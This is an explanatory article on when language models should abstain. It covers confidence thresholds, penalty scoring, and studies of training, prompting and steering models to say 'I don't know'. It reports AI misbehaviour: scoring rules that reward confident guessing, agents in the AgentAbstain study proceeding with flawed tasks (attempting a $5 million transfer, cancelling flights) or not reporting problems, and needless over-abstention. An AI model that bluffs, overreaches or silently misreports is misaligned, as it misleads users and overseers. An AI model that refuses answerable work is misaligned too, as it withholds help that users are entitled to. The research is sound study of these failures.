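The comparison between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that scoring only on accuracy can reward guessing, but not that it made o4-mini guess. The models come from different generations and probably differ in many other ways. OpenAI says that evaluations set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half the questions while accuracy-only tests still dominated the leaderboards, so the incentive can be resisted.

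New benchmarks would not remove another cause of bluffing. The automatic scorers that developers use in instruction tuning often give higher scores to confident responses, whether right or wrong. A developer could report results on a reformed benchmark and still train the model with a scorer that rewards bluffing.

### A score that makes abstention worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose an open-rubric evaluation in which each question comes with a confidence target t. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

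p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering in exactly those cases. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t = 0.5, 3 points when t = 0.75 (the preprint misprints this as 2), and 9 points when t = 0.9.

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (ordinary scoring) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
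|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 70% | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

A model that is 70% sure should therefore answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. On the SimpleQA results above, a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer would give gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. Both would have scored higher by abstaining every time, although neither was tested under this rule.

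Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine use them, and the American SAT once did. One change Kalai and colleagues want is for the instructions to state the confidence threshold above which a model should answer, which earlier tests of language models mostly did not do. AA-Omniscience has an unstated threshold that is in effect 0.5, so a model that abstains whenever it is less than 90% sure will lose points, even though a hospital might prefer it. If the instructions state the threshold, the same model can answer only when it is 90% sure on one test and when it is 50% sure on another, and the choice of threshold no longer decides which model wins.

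The other is to put these targets into the main benchmarks, including SWE-bench. A few hallucination tests will have little influence if hundreds of other benchmarks reward guessing.

A model has what Kalai and colleagues call "behavioral calibration" if it abstains whenever its chance of being right is below the target. It does not have to state a probability. An auditor can check for behavioral calibration by running the same questions at several targets. As the target rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and the share of its answers that are right should stay above the target.

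### Setting the threshold from costs

For a benchmark, almost any set of thresholds will do. A clinic has to choose one that suits its own work, and the choice depends on two costs. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and D the cost of passing the question to a person. Suppose for now that a right answer costs nothing and that the person is always right. The expected cost of answering is (1 − p) × W, so the model should answer only if

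(1 − p) × W < D, or p > 1 − D/W.

Suppose a clinic scores the harm of a wrong dose (W) at 100 and the burden of a pharmacist's check (D) at 5. The model should then answer only if it is at least 95% confident. If a wrong homework hint scores 2 and a teacher's help scores 1, the threshold is 50%. Only the ratio of W to D matters, so the clinic can judge that a wrong dose is about twenty times as bad as an extra check without putting a price on a wrong dose. On an open-rubric test, the matching penalty for a wrong answer is W/D − 1, which is 19 points for the dose and 1 point for the homework.

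This rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the modern form. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system should answer only when the probability of being right is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 80%. Here c is D/W. The same paper points out that the system only needs to determine whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

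The clinic from the first section can use these costs to compare its two options: 35 wrong answers with 300 questions passed to a nurse, or 250 wrong answers with none passed on. With W = 100 and D = 5, the first option totals 5,000 and the second 25,000. With W = 2 and D = 1, the totals are 370 and 500. The first option has the lower total until D, the cost of the nurse's time on one question, exceeds about 72% of W, the cost of an error, because the model would have answered 215 of those 300 questions wrongly.

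The person who receives the question, such as a nurse, can also be wrong. If that happens with probability q, the expected loss from passing the question on is D + qW, and the threshold drops to 1 − q − D/W. For the drug dose, a pharmacist who is wrong 3% of the time lowers it from 95% to 92%. D also depends on who is available. If the pharmacist is always right but so busy that D rises from 5 to 20, the threshold is 80%. For a caller at night with nobody to turn to, D is the harm of having no answer at all, which may be considerable. Abstention therefore usually causes some loss in practice, even though benchmarks score it as zero.

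### When the model's confidence is wrong

This assumes that the system's estimate of p is accurate. If a model reports 95% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time, a clinic that follows the rule will accept them at an expected cost of 20 each, when checking an answer costs 5.

Pattern recognition researchers encountered this problem long ago. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, goes further, stating that the rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence from data. This applies to language models, whose confidence can only be estimated from data.

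In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence and to either answer or abstain, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points per error. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence. The models hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose and kept answering almost every question.

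The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. The decision rule was right for these penalties, but the stated confidence was far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's averaged 91%, with a calibration error of about 84 points. The gap would be smaller on routine work, because these questions are extremely hard, but the rule cannot make up for stated confidence that does not reflect how likely an answer is to be wrong.

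Correcting the model's confidence before applying the threshold works better. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) studied 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, converted the result into a probability using questions already marked right or wrong, and then applied the threshold to that probability without relying on the model to apply it. At t = 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At t = 0.75, they answered 17%, and 82% were right. These figures are close to what the theory requires.

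However, the correction did not always carry over to new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of factual questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the models answered too often at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if they had always abstained. When it was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, they were too cautious. A hospital therefore can't assume that a threshold set on general-knowledge questions will hold for its own patients.

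### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open-rubric evaluation gives the model the threshold and lets it decide whether to answer. OpenAI tried this for the Nature paper. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"* describes running four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with different instructions about abstaining. According to Moon, the models abstained more at higher thresholds, as the theory predicts. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero.

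Moon's smaller models abstained less often when the threshold was raised, the opposite of the intended effect. With Kalai's wording and a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. The reply format affected abstention far more than the threshold did, so the rise to 91% is not evidence of caution.

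Models' poor estimates of their own accuracy cannot fully explain the failure, because Moon also told them the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. They did better when the problem came without a question to answer, so part of the difficulty seems to be applying the rule to their own answers. Two larger open models did respond to a supplied probability, but their abstention on real questions still rose by only about 3 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

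Other evidence suggests that models do use some sense of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that four models' stated confidence predicted which questions they would abstain on, even after controlling for a second measure of confidence. The findings are compatible because a model may abstain on the questions it is least sure of and still use the same confidence threshold whatever the penalty.

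The theory describes how a model should behave to get the best score, so these results do not refute it. Kalai and colleagues wrote that existing models might or might not have behavioral calibration. The results do mean that stating a threshold in the instructions will not by itself make today's models safer. The hope is that developers will train models to do well on such tests, but experiments will have to show whether training can achieve this. A high abstention rate on an open-rubric test is not enough to show that a model follows the threshold, so a buyer should ask how the rate changes when the threshold changes.

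### Unequal errors and unequal users

The scoring counts every wrong answer as one error, even though a dose that is 5% too high may do no harm and one that is ten times too high may kill. The cost rule can handle this if W varies with the question. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection differs from case to case. Under such a rule, a hospital's chatbot could tell visitors the opening hours at 60% confidence but require 99% to answer a question about insulin. However, each question must first be classified, and a misclassified question will get the wrong threshold.

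Long answers cause another difficulty, because Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood. They accept that degrees of error would be more natural. If a discharge letter makes ten independent statements, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Under a 75% confidence target, the model should decline to write the letter. A sensible assistant would write it and omit or flag the doubtful parts. Similarly, a model that needs a child's weight should ask for it, but a test with only three outcomes has no good way to score a question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are incomplete, but argue that they are better than grading answers only as right or wrong.

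Someone must also set W and D. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harm impractical for a benchmark, since harm depends on the problem and the users, and they accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds. An organization using a model can't settle for arbitrary thresholds, and the people who choose the values may not bear the consequences. If a benefits office treats a wrong refusal as twice as bad as using a caseworker's time, its threshold is 50%. For a claimant who could lose her home, the refusal might be twenty times as bad, which would raise the threshold to 95%. The office pays for the caseworker, while the claimant suffers most of the harm from an error, so an office left to itself has a reason to choose the lower threshold.

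Even a well-chosen threshold can treat groups of users differently. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can therefore say "I don't know" to a question in that language. This is good calibration, but in a public office it means that Māori speakers must wait for a staff member to answer while English speakers get an immediate reply. The wait may be long if few staff speak Māori.

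A threshold can also let through more errors for one group than for another. For example, a model might give 1,000 answers at 95% confidence, 900 to native speakers and 100 to recent immigrants. If 97% of the first group's answers are right and 77% of the second's, the overall figure is 95%, and the model looks well calibrated. With W = 100 and D = 5, the answers to immigrants carry an average loss of 23 each, well above D, so the office should have passed all of them to a caseworker. These numbers are invented, but Moon's result with the two sets of questions shows that a correction can work on one kind of material and fail on another.

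The remedy is to check calibration separately for each group, which requires enough marked answers from each. In Moon's test of one 7-billion-parameter model at a threshold of 75%, a correction based on 100 marked questions did worse than always abstaining, and one based on 200 did slightly better. An office that serves speakers of twenty languages might need several thousand marked answers before it could rely on a single threshold for all of them.

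## Experiments that train or prompt models to abstain

Suppose a model would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong if it had to answer them all. When it may abstain, it skips 200 questions, 120 of which it would have got wrong. Coverage is then 80%. Of the 800 answers it gives, 80 are wrong, so selective error falls from 20% to 10%. However, the model would have answered the other 80 skipped questions correctly.

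If the model had skipped 200 questions at random, it would have avoided only about 40 errors and lost about 160 right answers, and selective error would have stayed at 20%. The number of abstentions is therefore not enough to judge a method. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) make the model guess the answer to every question it skipped. This lets them also calculate the share of errors that abstention prevents (here 120 of 200, or 60%) and the share of right answers that still reach the user (720 of 800, or 90%). They add the two shares and subtract 1, which gives 0.5 here. Random abstention scores about 0, and perfect abstention scores 1.

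Results also depend on the choice of questions. Some tests use questions that lack necessary information, and others ask about obscure facts. A model that asks for a child's weight when it is missing might still invent a dose for a rare drug, so it would do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

### How often models abstain when they should

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues built *AbstentionBench* (2025) from 20 datasets with about 35,000 questions, including questions with false premises, questions with missing details and questions about events nobody can yet know about. They found that larger models did little better than smaller ones, and that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Such training typically uses problems that all have an answer and rewards a model for reaching it, so it doesn't reward recognizing that a problem cannot be solved.

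*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports figures for two related models that fit this pattern. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base as DeepSeek-V3. On a test drawn largely from AbstentionBench, R1 abstained on 52% of the unanswerable questions and V3 on 58%. On another test, Abstain-QA, the figures were 9% and 31%. R1 also abstained needlessly less often on both tests, so it was more inclined to answer in general. Both models date from around the start of 2025. Newer models such as Gemini 4 Carbon often abstain when they lack a fact, but that does not show whether they would notice a missing premise.

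Abstention is harder for agents, because an agent can do damage before it stops. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task is sound and the other differs in a single detail that should stop the agent, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or contradictory records. A model passes the pair only if it carries out the sound task and, on the flawed one, declines or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always declines therefore scores zero, and one that chose at random would pass at most a quarter of the pairs.

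The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, but their errors differed. Gemini handled 90.5% of the sound tasks correctly but only 65.4% of the flawed ones, while Opus handled 76.5% of the sound tasks and 79.0% of the flawed ones. A benefits office worried about wrongly stopping payments would prefer Opus, while one using an agent to compile harmless reports might prefer Gemini. On average, the 17 models succeeded on 80.6% of the sound tasks and 59.1% of the flawed ones. Not all failures on sound tasks were over-abstention, because some of these tasks needed several steps and an agent could try and fail.

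The agents were hardly more cautious when an action would change something. In their replies, they declined or asked for clarification in 63% of flawed tasks that involved an action such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 62% of those that only involved providing information. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

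Across all the flawed tasks, agents abstained properly in 59.9% of runs. In 17.8% they took no harmful action but never reported the problem, so a caseworker might assume the job was done. In 19.7% they went ahead with the task. In the remaining 2.6% they gave a reply that amounted to declining, but usually after they had already acted. Seven models, for example, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory.

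More information would not have prevented most of these failures. When the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had already seen the warning sign in a tool's output in 74% of failed runs. The exact rates are less certain, because each model tried each task only once and a program generated the tasks. However, three people reviewed 100 of the pairs, and each rated at least 94% of them as well designed.

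### Fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know"

In the simplest form of training, developers replace a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" and train the model on the corrected answers. If a question lacks the information needed to answer it, a person or a stronger model writes a suitable reply.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, to abstain. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the 4,600 training examples, in which the reply to an unanswerable question begins with an abstention and then explains what is missing. The researchers compared the trained model with the untrained one, with prompting that used five worked examples, and with a model fine-tuned on a much larger set.

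| | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Needlessly abstained on answerable ones | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the larger set | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% |

Training on the larger set made the model abstain most often on unanswerable questions, but also most often on answerable ones. For every 100 answerable questions, it gave about eight fewer correct answers than after training on the smaller set. The five-example prompt brought much of the benefit without any training, and one unanswerable question among the five examples was enough for the model to start abstaining.

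The original model abstained on answerable questions twice as often as on unanswerable ones. A developer who looked only at its overall abstention rate could have mistaken it for a moderately cautious model.

Models fine-tuned to abstain often do so less reliably on material unlike their training data. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which abstention varied considerably when questions were rephrased or came from a different source. One likely reason is that a model can match its training examples by learning a shortcut, such as saying "I don't know" whenever a question names an obscure person. In a hospital, a similar shortcut might make it abstain on a well-documented disease with an unusual name and answer confidently about a common drug used in a dangerous combination.

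### Separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to the same question and a program scores them. Training then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely. Developers can choose the scores so that abstaining is sometimes the best option.

After the fine-tuning, Liang and colleagues trained their small model in this way on a set of problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the scores were as follows.

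| Reply | Question has an answer | Question lacks information |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the missing information correctly identified | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

A second model judged whether the explanation was correct. The extra credit for a correct explanation matters because a nurse who reads "the child's weight is missing" can act on it. How people react to such replies is a separate question.

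The finished model, Abstain-R1, abstained on 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 9.4% for the original model. In 55.1% of cases it also identified what was missing, which the original almost never did. Needless abstentions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. Without the deduction for needless abstentions, their rate reached 36.2% and accuracy on answerable questions fell to 46.1%.

Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But the same model reached 67.5% when they left the unanswerable questions out of its training. That version almost never abstained needlessly, and it abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable questions. Compared with it, the model trained to abstain gave about ten fewer right answers per 100 answerable questions. A clinic might accept that loss to catch missing information,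 but a school might not if it uses the model for practice problems, since most of those are complete.

The scores also encourage the model to guess when it doesn't know an answer. Suppose it is 80% sure that a question has an answer but has no idea what the answer is. A wild guess has an expected score of about 0, while "I don't know" has an expected score of at most 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, so the model does better by guessing. Abstain-R1's rewards suit it to noticing incomplete questions. This is useful in a clinic but does not address the problem that Kalai and colleagues described, where the question is fine and the model lacks the fact.

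Abstain-R1's abstention improved less on tests from outside its training material. On Abstain-QA, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, a gain of 10 points compared with 59 on the researchers' own test. On a third test, SelfAware, the gain was 9 points, but the original model already abstained on 82% of the unanswerable questions, so it had less room to improve.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on short factual questions that all have an answer, and penalized wrong answers. For a stated confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and "IDK" earns 0. This is Kalai's open-rubric score multiplied by 1 − t, so it rewards the same decisions.

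In an earlier round of work, they tested whether the incentive matters by training one version of the model with these penalties and another with ordinary scoring. They then scored both with penalties, at thresholds of 60% and 80%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the version trained with penalties averaged 0.034 and the other about −0.133. On NQ-Open, another question set, the averages were −0.037 and about −0.347. Two models with 1.7 billion parameters showed the same pattern. These results support Kalai's view that scoring only right answers teaches models to guess. But on NQ-Open, all three models trained with penalties scored below zero, so they would have done better by always abstaining, which scores zero.

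In the main experiment, the researchers compared four variants of the penalty training and ran each three times. The best variant answered 27.6% of the TriviaQA questions, and 22.1% of those answers were wrong. Without the penalty training, the same model answered 79.4%, and 42.9% of its answers were wrong. The training made the model much more cautious, but repeated runs differed so much that the researchers could not say which training choices helped.

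The model also did not learn to follow the threshold. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only 2.0 percentage points, about the same as the 2.2-point drop in a variant whose rewards ignored the stated threshold. Moon found something similar in untrained models.

Part of the difficulty is that reinforcement learning compares a model's replies to the same question with one another. If none of them abstains, the right answers earn 1 − t and the wrong ones lose t, where t is the threshold. The difference is always 1, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training. It matters only if at least one reply abstains, and a model that rarely abstains produces few such sets of replies. The main experiment used only 504 training questions, and Terven and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning cannot teach abstention. A large laboratory could generate many more replies and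 might get better results.

### Checking the answer instead of retraining the model

Terven's team had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to show. The procedure has four steps.

1. The original model writes a short answer.
2. The selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, estimates whether the answer is true. It has learned to do this from 8,000 answers already marked right or wrong.
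3. A formula fitted on another 500 marked answers corrects the estimate.
4. The user sees the answer if the corrected probability is above the threshold, and "IDK" otherwise.

Unlike an assessor, the selector judges an answer the model has already written. The researchers compared it with a filter that uses less compute, which prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true and corrects the probability in the same way. The table converts their percentages into counts per 1,000 TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

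| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt only | 453 | 341 | 206 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 215 | 61 | 724 |
| Original model with filter | 155 | 47 | 798 |
| Original model with selector | 264 | 45 | 691 |

The selector let through about as many errors as the filter but 109 more correct answers. Most of the difference arose at the 85% threshold, where the filter showed answers to only two of 2,000 questions. The selector showed answers to 21% of the questions, and 11% of those answers were wrong.

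The selector still greatly reduces the number of right answers. With the threshold only in the prompt, the model gave 189 more right answers than with the selector, but also 296 more wrong ones. With the selector, a pupil working alone would get no help with more than two-thirds of the questions.

When the researchers applied the selector to NQ-Open without refitting it, 43% of the answers it showed were wrong, compared with 64% for the filter. The selector still scored worse than always abstaining. Some correct answers were marked wrong because the automatic marking rejected any wording not on its list. One of the researchers' annotators checked 150 responses with ChatGPT's help and found that 40 of those marked wrong were correct. Correcting these marks left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged and did not give it a clearly positive score on NQ-Open.

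To train such a selector, a hospital would need many marked answers from its own work. Terven's team used answers to 2,000 questions. The result on NQ-Open suggests that general-knowledge questions would be a poor substitute.

### Stating the stakes in the prompt

An organization that only buys access to a commercial model can still change the model's instructions. Zong and colleagues propose I-CALM, a method in which the prompt includes the score for each outcome, five principles (such as making no assumptions without evidence), and a request that the model state its confidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is greater than 0.4 only if p is above 70%.

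The researchers tested I-CALM on PopQA, a set of short questions, many of them about obscure facts. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini per 1,000 questions, calculated from the researchers' percentages. For the third row, they sorted answers by the model's stated confidence and showed the same number of answers as I-CALM did.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained, would have been right | Abstained, would have been wrong |
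|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 453 | 517 | 3 | 27 |
| "Say 'I don't know' if uncertain" | 226 | 64 | 257 | 453 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 382 | 182 | 83 | 353 |
| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 86 | 350 |

The plain instruction prevented the most errors but also lost more than half of the correct answers. Its effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%. If a school reused a successful prompt with a different model, its AI tutor could respond "I don't know" to almost every question.

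Zong and colleagues describe GPT-5 mini's reaction to the plain instruction as excessive, but whether a model abstains too much depends on how serious the errors it avoids are. With the penalties used earlier for a drug dose, 100 for an error and 5 for a pharmacist's check, the total penalty is 9,950 for the plain instruction and 22,180 for I-CALM. Sending all 1,000 questions to the pharmacist would total only 5,000, so neither prompt is good enough on questions this hard. With the penalties for a homework hint, 2 and 1, the two prompts are almost equal at 838 and 836, and the cut-off on stated confidence does slightly better at 800. These totals assume that the person who takes over is always right.

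The simple cut-off worked slightly better than the elaborate I-CALM prompt on GPT-5 mini, but I-CALM did better on the other two models. The difference was largest on Llama, where I-CALM let through 80% of the right answers and the cut-off let through 64% at the same coverage.

For GPT-5 mini, removing only the points from the prompt raised coverage from 56% to 76% and selective error from 36% to 43%. Removing only the request for a confidence figure lowered coverage to 25%. Removing only the principles raised coverage to 68% and selective error to 42%, so even rather general advice about honesty had a noticeable effect.

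However, the model did not use the points to calculate whether to answer. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made it answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but selective error barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a strong effect, but the model still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it was capable of giving, even though a right answer earned only 1 point and abstaining was always the better choice. The announced points seem to work as a hint about how cautious to be.

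The researchers repeated the comparison on 15 combinations of models and question sets. In 14 of them, the complete prompt was better than versions with fewer parts at getting models to abstain on the right questions. All the questions had short, checkable answers, so the results may not hold for longer texts such as discharge letters.

### The thresholds models already have

Models seem to use their own confidence when deciding whether to abstain, even though their response to penalties is muddled. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind first made models choose among four answers to each question, then offered "abstain" as a fifth choice. The probability a model had given its original answer, corrected using graded questions, was by far the best predictor of whether it would abstain. GPT-4o abstained half the time when this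 probability was about 77%. For Gemma 3 27B, a rough calculation from its published accuracy, abstention rate and sensitivity to confidence puts the same halfway point somewhere near 40%.

To test whether confidence was a cause of abstention, the researchers altered Gemma's confidence directly. They recorded the model's internal activity on 25 questions where its confidence was high and 25 where it was low, and took the difference between the averages. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Most of the effect came through changes in the model's confidence in the answers, and less through a change in how much confidence it required before answering.

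A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still use it poorly. Getting GPT-4o and Gemma to abstain more often proved much easier than getting them to abstain on the right questions. When GPT-4o had to choose an answer, it got 637 of 1,000 questions right. With the option to abstain, it skipped 566 questions, answered 300 correctly and got 134 wrong. It therefore gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones, whereas skipping the same number of questions at random would have avoided about 205 wrong answers. Steering Gemma had a similar result. The share of questions it answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

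The thresholds calculated earlier were 95% for a drug dose and 50% for a homework hint. GPT-4o's halfway point of 77% is too low for the drug dose and too high for the hint, and a halfway point of 40% is too low for both. A different prompt would probably change GPT-4o's figure, since this one warned it that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

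Asking for a particular threshold does not solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and varied T. They found that its halfway point followed roughly the formula

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6, with both in per cent.

When the instruction set the confidence threshold T at only 46%, GPT-4o abstained half the time at 80% confidence. According to the formula, a clinic that wants the model to abstain half the time at 95% confidence should set T at about 73%. If it sets T at 95%, the model will abstain more than half the time even when it is certain. Abstention also falls gradually as confidence rises. With T at 46%, the fitted curve implies that GPT-4o would skip about 30% of questions on which it was 95% confident and answer about a quarter of those on which it was 60% confident.

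Gemma behaved differently with the same wording, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80%. The researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. A hospital therefore has to adjust the threshold by trial on its own marked questions, rather than use a standard value for medicine, and start again if it changes the model or the prompt. None of the models in this study reasoned before answering, so reasoning models may behave differently.

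In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why models answer despite internal signs that they should not. They studied ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every possible next piece of text. The researchers took the highest score among pieces that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among those that begin a phrase such as "insufficient evidence". A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the margin matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases. It was generally lower for unanswerable questions, but still positive for 27% of them.

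They then looked for the parts of each model that determine the margin. A language model has many small components arranged in layers, and each adds something to the scores. The researchers gave every component an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates towards open, and in another towards closed. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this push, about 5% of the total in a typical model. Those in the earlier layers mostly favoured answering, while others in the later layers favoured abstention, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

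Strengthening the late components barely reduced the number of unsupported answers, even when the researchers multiplied the components' effect by 1,000. They had more success training a small separate program to decide, from the activity of these components, whether the model should answer. Its decisions were correct more often than decisions based on the model's own margin, by 12.2 percentage points, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The improvement carried over to question sets outside its training.

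This is one of the few results in which abstention improved without an increase in over-abstention. The method requires access to the model's internals, so the developer of a closed commercial model could use it, but a customer could not. The experiment used questions that had no answer or lacked necessary information, so it does not show whether the same components signal that a model has never learned a particular fact.

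### Answering only from supplied documents

A benefits office can give the model the relevant rules instead of relying on what it learned in training. When a caseworker asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the office's documents and passes them to the model, with an instruction to answer only from them. If the passages don't contain the answer, the model should abstain. This makes the model's task easier to define, because people can check whether a passage contains the answer but can't look up what a model has learned.

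Models still make mistakes at this narrower task, which two of the three question sets in the study by Nguyen and colleagues test. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that a passage appears to answer but does not. MuSiQue's questions require facts from several documents, and the researchers used versions with one document missing. They measured how well each model's margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study's lowest score was 0.640, from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, and its highest was 0.913, from a Qwen model with 9 billion on MuSiQue. With the weaker model, a caseworker would often get an answer drawn from a passage about a similar but different benefit.

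Contradictory documents are harder still, even for leading models. In one AgentAbstain task, the agent has to prepare a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a law and check its status against a register. In the flawed version, the file is marked 2024 but the register lists 2025, so the agent should stop and report the mismatch. On tasks with conflicting evidence, the models passed an average of 28% of the pairs, the lowest figure for any type of problem. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 40%. The models usually did well on the sound versions, so most failures came from carrying on despite the conflict.

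These systems can over-abstain when the search program misses a relevant passage, perhaps because a claimant describes her situation in everyday words and the rule uses legal ones. The model then correctly reports that the documents it received don't contain the answer, and the claimant waits for a caseworker to find a rule that is on the agency's website. Training the model to abstain better will not help her, because the fault is in the search. Relaxing the instruction so that the model can answer from memory would get her an answer sooner, but that answer might be based on last year's rule.

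In AgentAbstain, the models passed 67% of the pairs in which the flawed task lacked a necessary tool, far more than when they had to notice that information was missing or contradictory. A model might therefore abstain more dependably if its search program could return "no relevant rule found" instead of always passing on the nearest passages. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but an office could do so with little effort by collecting questions that its documents do not answer and trying both versions of the program on them.

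## Predicting a model's errors before it is used

A model that rarely abstains when it should can still be useful if an assessor, trained on the model's past results, predicts which questions the model will get wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes that organizations choose a model and its assessor as a pair, based on how often the model succeeds and how well the assessor predicts its failures.

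The paper describes a competition in which software agents had to find their way to rewards. The agent Sparklemotion succeeded more often than the agent Juohmaru, but its failures were much harder to predict, so a buyer might reasonably prefer Juohmaru. Forecasts that used only each agent's average success rate had a Brier score of 0.176 (lower is better). Adding the size, distance and position of the reward lowered the score to 0.154, and using every known feature of the task lowered it only slightly further, to 0.148.

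People could predict a model's errors themselves, but they seem to be bad at it. In the supplement to a related Nature paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) cite a test in which people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. A model's own confidence can also be used to predict its errors, but this usually requires running the model first. An assessor can make its forecast without running the model, and an organization can train several assessors to forecast different things, such as errors, harmful content or delays.

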